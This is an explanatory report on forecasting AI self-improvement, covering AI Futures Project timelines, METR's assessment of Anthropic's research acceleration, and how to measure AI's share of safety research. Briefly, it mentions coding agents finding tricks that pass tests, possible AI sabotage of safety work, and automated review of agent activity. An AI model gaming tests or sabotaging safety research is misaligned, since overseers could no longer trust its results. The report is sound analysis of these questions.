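The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, breaks the process into milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so capable that a company would rather rely entirely on it than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

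Both definitions use a preference test, which compares AI working alone with people working alone. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of useful software a month without AI, the AI could produce 110 without them, and together they produce 400. The company has an Automated Coder, because it would choose the AI's 110 units over the engineers' 100. But laying off the engineers would still reduce the company's output by almost three quarters.

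This makes the milestone easier to reach than it sounds, and a single unusual task that only people can do won't delay it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) described the Automated Coder in stronger terms, as AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff. In the example, the AI passes the preference test but replaces the staff only in the sense that it matches what they could do without the AI.

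The group's model divides the path into stages. AI first automates coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. The AI then has to acquire research taste, or skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher has the taste of the top human researcher and can run the whole research programme. After that, the model simulates how quickly AI improves itself.

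Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) comes later and is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its definition has no preference test, and "virtually all" brings back the vagueness that makes it hard to tell when AGI has arrived. TED-AI is much closer to the usual idea of AGI than the other two milestones, which a system could reach while remaining poor at tasks such as law or teaching.

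### The November 2026 forecasts

A simple way to forecast the Automated Coder is to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated uplift at 2. He thought that the gain (uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means no effect) was doubling every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would correspond to an Automated Coder. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date around May 2028.

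The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, after an adjustment for an unusually strong model. That figure would bring the date forward to about November 2027. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time partly because researchers he respected thought progress was slower than the surveys suggested.

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced much earlier forecasts. Every forecaster in the group now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial, deliberate slowdown in development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030.

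The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then used several methods to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
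| Extend employees' reported speed-ups exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
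| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of the same data. Several depend on what Anthropic or its employees reported, and the group's own model assumes the 1.7-fold speed-up. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

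The February date deserves the least trust. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's total pace had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. When a model and an uncertain measurement disagree sharply, a forecaster should normally settle somewhere between them. Discarding every simulation that doesn't match the measurement instead gives the model's original forecast very little influence. When the group also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

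The forecasts also leave out the chance of a deliberate slowdown. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, the overall probability is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48,

or 48%. A forecaster could therefore agree with Lifland and colleagues that the event is likely without a slowdown, but still bet against it in a question about what will actually happen.

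### When progress keeps accelerating

Automating research tells us who or what does the work. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly research effort grows and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists often describe this with a formula in which

the growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ · A^(−β).

Here A is the level of the technology. It could measure AI capability, but Cunningham and colleagues use it for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. L is the amount of research effort, whether from people or AI.

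The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles.

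With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. This has been the normal pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate.

AI could break this pattern by making research effort grow along with the technology. If L grows in proportion to A, the two terms combine into A^(λ−β). The growth rate then rises with A only if λ exceeds β, meaning that the benefit of extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

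For example, suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by about 15%. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 10.4 and the one after that 9.1. If the formula held indefinitely, an infinite number of doublings would take less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. The formula can't hold forever, because real progress would reach some limit first.

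If β is 0.9 instead, the doublings take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months. AI does the same share of the research in both cases, but here progress gradually slows.

Research effort may also fail to keep up with A. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most five times faster, by Amdahl's law. Near that limit, L barely grows while ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress would then slow until AI could take over the remaining work or the company added more people.

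### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI research had reached self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026. They multiply three factors, and if the product is greater than 1, AI capabilities will keep accelerating even without more staff or computing power.

- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. In the formula above, it equals λ/β. Both efficiency and effort seem to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
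- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. This means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.
- The response of research to capability is how much more productive research becomes with each extra point on the index. This is the hardest part to measure.

With these values, the loop sustains itself only if each point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reported speed-ups to estimate that each point had raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and concluded that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining.

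In a year when algorithmic efficiency triples, the index rises by about 7 points. At 9% per point, that makes research almost twice as productive. But research effort has had to triple each year to keep efficiency tripling, so companies still need more people and chips to make up the difference. At 15% per point, the threshold, better AI would provide roughly the whole increase.

The result is sensitive to figures that outsiders don't know well. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year, an estimate that covers only the first phase of training. They also cite an estimate of tenfold yearly improvement that covers every part of building a model. If research effort still tripled, the tenfold figure would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then exceed the threshold, reversing the conclusion.

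Other evidence points in the opposite direction. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If so, companies are getting less progress from each unit of effort, and the threshold is higher. Nobody outside the companies can tell which correction is larger, because there are no public data on how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI.

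The 9% may also be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues thought it had been increasing, and they didn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two months later, Lifland and colleagues argued that each extra point on the index had recently brought a larger increase in uplift. This is a good reason to expect the loop to strengthen, though it doesn't establish that AI has crossed the threshold.

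Several bottlenecks could prevent this. AI might write excellent code but choose poor experiments, or companies might run out of good training data. Computing power could be an even bigger problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. If each new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers could spend much of their time waiting for chips.

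Acceleration might also start and then stop. AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, such as software whose speed a computer can easily measure. If this software runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI could double its speed, perhaps very quickly, but could improve it no further. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Someone watching the first few months could easily mistake it for lasting acceleration.

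Faster AI research also might not produce AGI. It requires only the abilities that help improve AI, and AI could advance quickly in these while remaining mediocre at most other jobs. Research on algorithms suits AI because computers can quickly check many of the answers. A system trained on such problems might learn little about running a hospital. These narrow improvements could eventually spread to other work, but the delay would matter to anyone using recursive self-improvement as a sign of AGI.

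### Which version could settle a question?

Assisted research sets too low a bar for a trigger, because companies already have it. Forecasters could instead predict when the speed-up will reach a certain size, but that would require an agreed way of measuring it. People's reports of their own productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues compare a METR survey of technical workers, who reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, with a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic. They thought the upward trend was clear but the size of the effect was hard to interpret.

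Self-sustaining acceleration has the most precise mathematical definition but is the hardest to observe. Companies keep adding chips and researchers, so faster progress doesn't show that AI would have accelerated without them. Better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power. A resolver would have to separate these effects from AI's direct contribution to research, using spending records that companies don't publish. In the example where λ exceeds β by 0.2, the growth rate rises by only 15% over a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation between models. The acceleration would become obvious too late to serve as a warning.

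Automated research is the best basis for a forecasting question, but the wording has to distinguish what AI can do from what companies let it do. Cunningham and colleagues count R&D as automatable once AI can match or beat human researchers' improvements at the same cost, even if slow adoption or regulation keeps people employed. A question that resolves only when a company has no human researchers left could therefore resolve years too late.

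The preference tests set a better threshold, but no company is likely to carry one out by giving up either its staff or its AI. Executives asked which they would prefer to keep may shape their answers to impress investors or avoid alarming regulators. An outside evaluator could instead give an AI-only group and a human-only group the same research problems, the same budget and several months, then compare the results. This would be expensive, and the company would have to give the evaluator access to its strongest internal system.

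The Automated Coder would be easier to test this way, because the evaluator could check whether the software worked. It should also arrive earlier, while people still choose the experiments. The Superhuman AI Researcher is closer to the change that worries forecasters, but judging its research taste takes longer, since a good research direction may not pay off for months. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, an evaluator who waited for those results might publish a verdict after the AI had helped build its successor.

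A company's own safety rating would be quicker. According to the newsletter post *2027*, OpenAI classified Astra 6.2 as "High" for AI self-improvement in November 2026. If that is accurate, the rating gives forecasters a dated public event, but it doesn't establish that AI can do all the research. OpenAI also decides what "High" means and whether its model qualifies.

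## Measuring acceleration inside Anthropic

The estimate that led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report, published on November 5, compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called its access to the company's internal data unprecedented, so the report is a good guide to what a resolver would need to settle a question about recursive self-improvement. It also suggests how much a company can still keep from everyone except the evaluator.

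### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

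thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it saw, which covers most of what goes into a new model. The list includes benchmark scores for internal models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, records of which staff had produced which advances, the amount of code people merged, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much faster staff thought AI made them.

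Each kind of data helps rule out a different explanation for the acceleration. If Anthropic had doubled its research staff, its models might have improved faster with no help from AI, and only headcount records could show that. METR was confident that another possible cause, faster growth in training compute, was not responsible.

The scores for unreleased models were probably the hardest data to replace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw results for three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. These results make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. As thezvi notes, someone who had only the public models could still argue this.

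Anthropic still controlled some of what METR learned. The scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and the company withheld information in a few cases. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data and did some of the analysis. METR believed they knew as much as anyone at the company about measuring acceleration there. This made them very useful, but it also meant that METR relied partly on Anthropic's own approach to the problem.

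### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's method uses a large table of models and benchmarks to jointly estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model gets a high score by doing well on tests that most models fail. The index can therefore keep rising after the best models reach full marks on the older tests.

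METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's best models have improved 1.9 times as fast on benchmarks since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, models that had been gaining 10 points a year would gain 19 in the following year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

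Doubling the slope requires more than twice the research output, at least if computing power keeps growing at the same rate. According to the figures Cunningham and colleagues used, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to Epoch's index. Suppose a company used to gain 14 points a year, half from bigger training runs and half from a tripling of efficiency. To gain 28 points while bigger runs still supplied 7, it would need 21 from better algorithms, which means three triplings, or a 27-fold improvement in efficiency in one year. Anthropic's real figures are secret, but the example helps explain why METR, before looking at the evidence, thought a large acceleration would be surprising.

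The result also depends on which shape the analyst fits to the data. In its work on whether AI has accelerated, Epoch AI compared seven shapes, including a straight line, a line with one bend, and several curves. A line that can bend always fits the data at least as well as one that can't, so Epoch used a statistical criterion that penalises extra complexity to decide whether to include the bend. For Anthropic, the period after the bend lasted only about a year and contained few models, so one unusually strong model near the end could considerably change the slope of that part of the line.

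When METR tried other reasonable ways of analyzing the data, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. This range matters more than the confidence interval, which covers only the noise in the data under METR's preferred method. An acceleration of 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from none, while 2.9 would be close to a tripling.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making its recent improvement look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own scores are probably a better guide than the combined ones. METR couldn't rule out either explanation, so Anthropic's pace may have nearly doubled or may have increased by less than half.

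All these figures concern tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier tasks might not have accelerated as much. Research includes a lot of messy work, such as deciding which result to pursue. But METR also thought the index had sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects, so the error could be in either direction.

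### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. The central estimate is that the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that gain is 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, the figure the AI Futures forecasters used.

The 80% is much harder to check than the 1.9 because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, then had to weigh AI against other factors such as new staff and better ideas. It thought causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic had likewise attributed the jump in capabilities with Mythos to human efforts, without giving details. If some of those human breakthroughs were still producing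 gains in October 2026, the share due to AI could be well below 80%.

Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with research and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. Anthropic claimed no full autonomy in any area its R&D Automation Index covers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The acceleration therefore came mainly from assisted research.

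The most dramatic figures came from Anthropic's employees. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

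Amdahl's law shows how large that difference could be. If human work takes half the time needed for progress and waiting for experiments takes the rest, speeding up the human work 12-fold makes overall progress only about 1.85 times faster. The earlier reported gain of about 6 times would make it 1.71 times faster. Doubling the reported gain, whether through a real change or a polling error, would therefore raise Anthropic's overall pace by only about 8%, so a resolver would learn little about that pace from the polls even if people had answered carefully.

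METR had raised similar doubts in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence (METR, 2026). The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question an earlier survey had put to staff and how long they had spent answering it. It also urged Anthropic to say openly if the company didn't find the survey very meaningful.

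Counting code avoids relying on people's opinions, but it has other problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could achieve. His calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which only Anthropic could check. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

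### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Readers can follow the argument about the index, but METR's confidence also depended on material they can't see.

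This problem most affects the question of whether progress will keep accelerating. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so other experts can't say which one METR might have missed.

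Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that the company had redacted a lot and made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR.

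This is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods. If Anthropic had discovered a much more efficient way to train models, publishing it could well speed up its competitors. METR nevertheless warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal. thezvi thought Anthropic deserved credit for allowing the investigation but should have redacted less. He wanted Congress to demand the full report, and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena the company. An official or committee allowed to read the full report in confidence could check METR's reasoning without revealing the methods to competitors.

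Later assessments may face fewer restrictions. Under a separate arrangement, Anthropic in October gave six METR employees access to its systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Assessments made on these terms would be a much better basis for resolving a forecast, although Anthropic might be able to redact the cause of a sudden speed-up if it were a detail of architecture.

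Without inside access, evaluators can still test the models that companies release. METR did this two weeks after the assessment in a separate study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The main difficulty is that, according to the study, these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Such tests are open to more scrutiny, but they can't show how fast a company's unreleased models are improving or how much its own staff gain from them.

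### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had published its own estimate of the speed-up in an August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

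According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". The public wording was accurate if it referred only to the central estimate. But if that estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, for example, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic suspected that the estimate was too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but "not yet" would still give a false impression of certainty.

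KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". McCandlish's reason for the redactions doesn't apply very well here. Anthropic could have kept the evidence private and still said that the speed-up was close to 2 and might already exceed it, which would have given competitors no method to copy.

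Anthropic's incentives were mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that it was pulling ahead of its competitors. But admitting that it had reached a danger threshold could alarm regulators and raise questions about its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling on the industry to slow down. None of this shows why Anthropic chose the August wording, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that a company always gains by exaggerating its progress.

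Anthropic's system cards, which it published with each new release to describe the model's abilities and risks, gave different figures. The Mythos card put the overall speed-up "well short of" 2. The Opus 5.5 card, published about six weeks before METR's report, estimated at least 1.5, and the Haiku 5.5 card gave about 1.7. METR's 1.9 was higher than the Haiku figure partly because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, so these figures shouldn't be read as monthly measurements of the same thing.

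### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The policy commits the company to assess dangerous capabilities and describes how it will respond to them. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic would reach the threshold if it observed or projected effective training compute growing as much in one year as it would in two years at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Effective training compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

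That wording uses a different baseline from METR's, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and the choice of baseline can determine whether progress counts as having doubled. A company that now gains 19 points a year has accelerated by a factor of 1.9 if it gained 10 a year during METR's period, but by a factor of about 2.4 if it is compared with an earlier period in which it gained 8 a year. The 2025 definition also counts a projected doubling, so Anthropic could reach the threshold before the faster progress had happened.

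METR's second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on November 5. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had proposed the self-sufficient AI population as a milestone, went further. It seemed to her, from reading the main report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

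Anthropic is not known to have declared this threshold crossed. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including its status under the policy. A forecasting question that relied on Anthropic's declaration would therefore have stayed unresolved, even though an outside evaluator thought the company was progressing about twice as fast as before.

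### How a twofold question should have resolved

If a question had asked whether AI would double Anthropic's pace of progress by the end of October 2026, several natural versions of the criteria would have produced different results from the same evidence.

| What the criteria require | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic declares that it has crossed its threshold | No known declaration | No |
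| METR's central estimate on Anthropic's index is at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
| METR judges that the overall pace is around twice the old rate | Most METR staff on the project thought so | Yes |
| AI alone has at least doubled the pace | About 1.7, from METR's guess of 80% | No |
| METR finds it plausible that Anthropic has crossed its early warning threshold | Plausible for the models of July 15 | Yes |

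If the question had specified none of these, it should have resolved as Ambiguous. The central estimate of 1.9 is below 2, and METR has doubts about how much of the increase came from AI, so resolving it Yes would not be justified. But the estimate is too uncertain to justify No, because its 95% interval extends well above 2.

A safety policy should treat the same evidence differently. Forecasters lose little if a question resolves as Ambiguous, but a company that waits for certainty could discover the acceleration after it has built much more dangerous models. If Anthropic thought in August that a doubling was plausible, it had good reason to prepare as though one had happened. In its May review, METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

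Even a Yes would have been difficult to date. METR's 1.9 is the slope of a straight line over about a year, so it doesn't show whether the pace changed during that year. Suppose Anthropic's pace rose steadily from the old rate in October 2025 and averaged 1.9 times that rate over the next 12 months. It would have passed 2 times the old rate around May 2026 and reached 2.8 times by October. A question about the current pace would then have resolved Yes in the spring, but a question about the whole year's progress would not have resolved Yes even in October, because the average would still have been just short of 2.

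## A majority of safety research done by AI

METR's staff measured how much faster Anthropic's research was going. Forecasters could also ask how much of the research AI was doing, and could limit the question to work that aims to keep AI safe. The criterion would then be met when AI does more than half of the safety research at a leading company.

Safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to detect or contain systems that don't. They might train a model to stop flattering its users, or write a test for deception. The programming is often the easy part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Safety researchers also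 have to decide which failures matter, whether a test measures the right thing, and whether a fix will still work in a more capable model. An AI system that did most safety research would need good judgement, which is the main reason to treat this trigger as a sign of general ability.

The other reason is that safety research helps people decide whether an AI system is safe to release. If AI did most of this research, those people would depend mainly on evidence that AI had produced. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such evidence could mislead them even if no AI system tried to sabotage the work. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act on the goals people intend, includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research could therefore look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people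 nor AI notice, leading people to conclude wrongly that the next system was safe.

The 50% threshold is arbitrary, since relying on AI for 49% of safety research is much the same as relying on it for 51%. A majority is easy to understand and remember, but forecasters could just as well ask about 20% or 90%. The bigger problem is that it is unclear what the percentage refers to.

### Half of what?

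A hypothetical laboratory has 20 safety researchers who use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. After three months, its managers tally which work the researchers did and which the agents did.

| Unit | People | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 60,000 | 540,000 | 90% |
| Experiments started | 300 | 1,200 | 80% |
| Hours worked | 10,000 | 30,000 | 75% |
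| Computing power, in chip-hours | 700,000 | 300,000 | 30% |
| Papers, by who led the project | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| Choices of what to study | 18 | 2 | 10% |

AI did most of the research according to the first three rows, and people did most of it according to the last three. These figures are consistent because the agents ran many small experiments, while the researchers started a few very large ones that used most of the computing power. The agents also worked around the clock, mostly on questions that people had chosen.

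Choices about what to study seem closest to what the trigger is about, but they are the hardest to count. A person may make one large choice, such as to study deception, and leave an AI agent to make hundreds of small ones about which prompts to try. If AI made 2 of 20 large choices and 480 of 500 small ones, its share would be 10% counting only the large choices and 93% counting them all.

AI's share can also pass half even if people hand none of their work over to it. If people keep running 300 experiments a quarter while agents increase theirs from 200 to 1,200, AI's share doubles from 40% to 80%. The extra experiments may be minor variations that nobody would have bothered to run before. Layoffs can also raise AI's share. If a company with 30 projects led by people and 20 led by AI dismissed half its researchers and so lost 15 of their projects, AI's share would rise from 40% to 57% without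 any improvement in the AI.

At real companies, the answer already depends on what is measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Agents therefore accounted for about 76% of the working time, having passed half some time after the start of June. But high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text and code the agents produced, and people still set the research priorities. A forecasting question about hours would have resolved Yes in the summer of 2026, even though one about who sets priorities would still have been open.

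OpenAI's figures cover all its research. For safety research in particular, Anthropic's figures on computing power are more useful. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week in July 2026, safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D. If AI drove a share x of all the R&D computing, its share of the safety computing was

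0.12x / 0.06 = 2x.

AI therefore drove most of the safety computing if x was above 25%. At 20%, people would still have driven 60% of it.

### The contribution paradox

One way to avoid choosing a unit is to ask how much research would be lost without AI. Suppose that removing AI would cut a laboratory's output by 60%, and removing the people would cut it by 95%. AI and the people would then each seem to have done most of the work, and their contributions would add up to 155%.

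This happens because people and AI are more productive together. If the laboratory produces 100 units of research, the people could produce 40 without AI, and the AI could produce 5 without people. The other 55 units exist only because they work together. Both calculations include those 55 units, so AI is credited with 60 and people with 95. Similarly, most operations need both a surgeon and an anaesthetist, so by the same reasoning each is responsible for nearly everything done in a hospital's operating theatre.

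The Shapley value, a standard way to divide joint output in economics, averages what each side adds when it joins first and when it joins second. AI adds 5 units if it joins first and 60 if it joins second, for an average of 32.5. People add 40 if they join first and 95 if they join second, for an average of 67.5. The two averages sum to the total output of 100, so by this measure AI did about a third of the research.

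This result depends on the Shapley value's convention of splitting the 55 joint units equally. AI's share would exceed half if it were credited with more than 45 of them, but no measurement can determine how many it deserves. The preference test from the AI Futures Project compares only the 40 with the 5, so it ignores the joint units, which are more than half of what the laboratory produces.

Nobody is likely to observe these losses, because a company won't send its researchers home for three months as a test. The size of the losses would also depend on how much time the company had to adjust. Without AI, researchers might at first be unable to maintain code that agents had written for them, but a year later, after hiring programmers, the company might have recovered half of what it had lost.

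### Where safety research ends

Even with an agreed unit, somebody has to decide which projects are safety research. Training a model to stop inventing facts makes it both safer and more useful as a product. The same is true of training a coding agent to solve the user's actual problem instead of finding a trick that passes the tests.

Whether AI does a majority of safety research could easily depend on whether projects that also advance capability are counted. Suppose a company has 30 projects that concern only safety, of which AI led 9, and 40 that serve safety and capability equally, of which AI led 30. AI led 30% of safety research if only the first group counts, but 56% (39 of 70 projects) if both do. It is plausible that AI would lead a larger share of the second group, because projects that improve a product often have a score that an agent can work to raise.

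Anthropic used the narrow definition for its figures on computing power. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and that it called the resulting figures conservative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the same 6–12% as going to "safety monitoring", which is a different activity.

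The difference between safety research and monitoring matters because AI already does nearly all the monitoring. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's systems flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach a human. Few people would call these reviews research, but a company could, and if it counted each one as a piece of safety work, AI's share would be above 99.9%.

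### What the companies report

The most familiar figure is that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how much AI contributes to safety research. Kwa points out that coding is only part of the job, even for a researcher who writes code every day. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude produces more. People may write a small and shrinking share of the code while the rest of the work waits for their decisions about it.

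Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure the rest of the job. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The scale rates how far AI has automated each task. The table combines the scale with Anthropic's results for August 2026.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
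|---|---|---|
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | 0% |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of the task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| 0 to 2 | Anything from nothing to speeding up parts of the task | Less than 10% |

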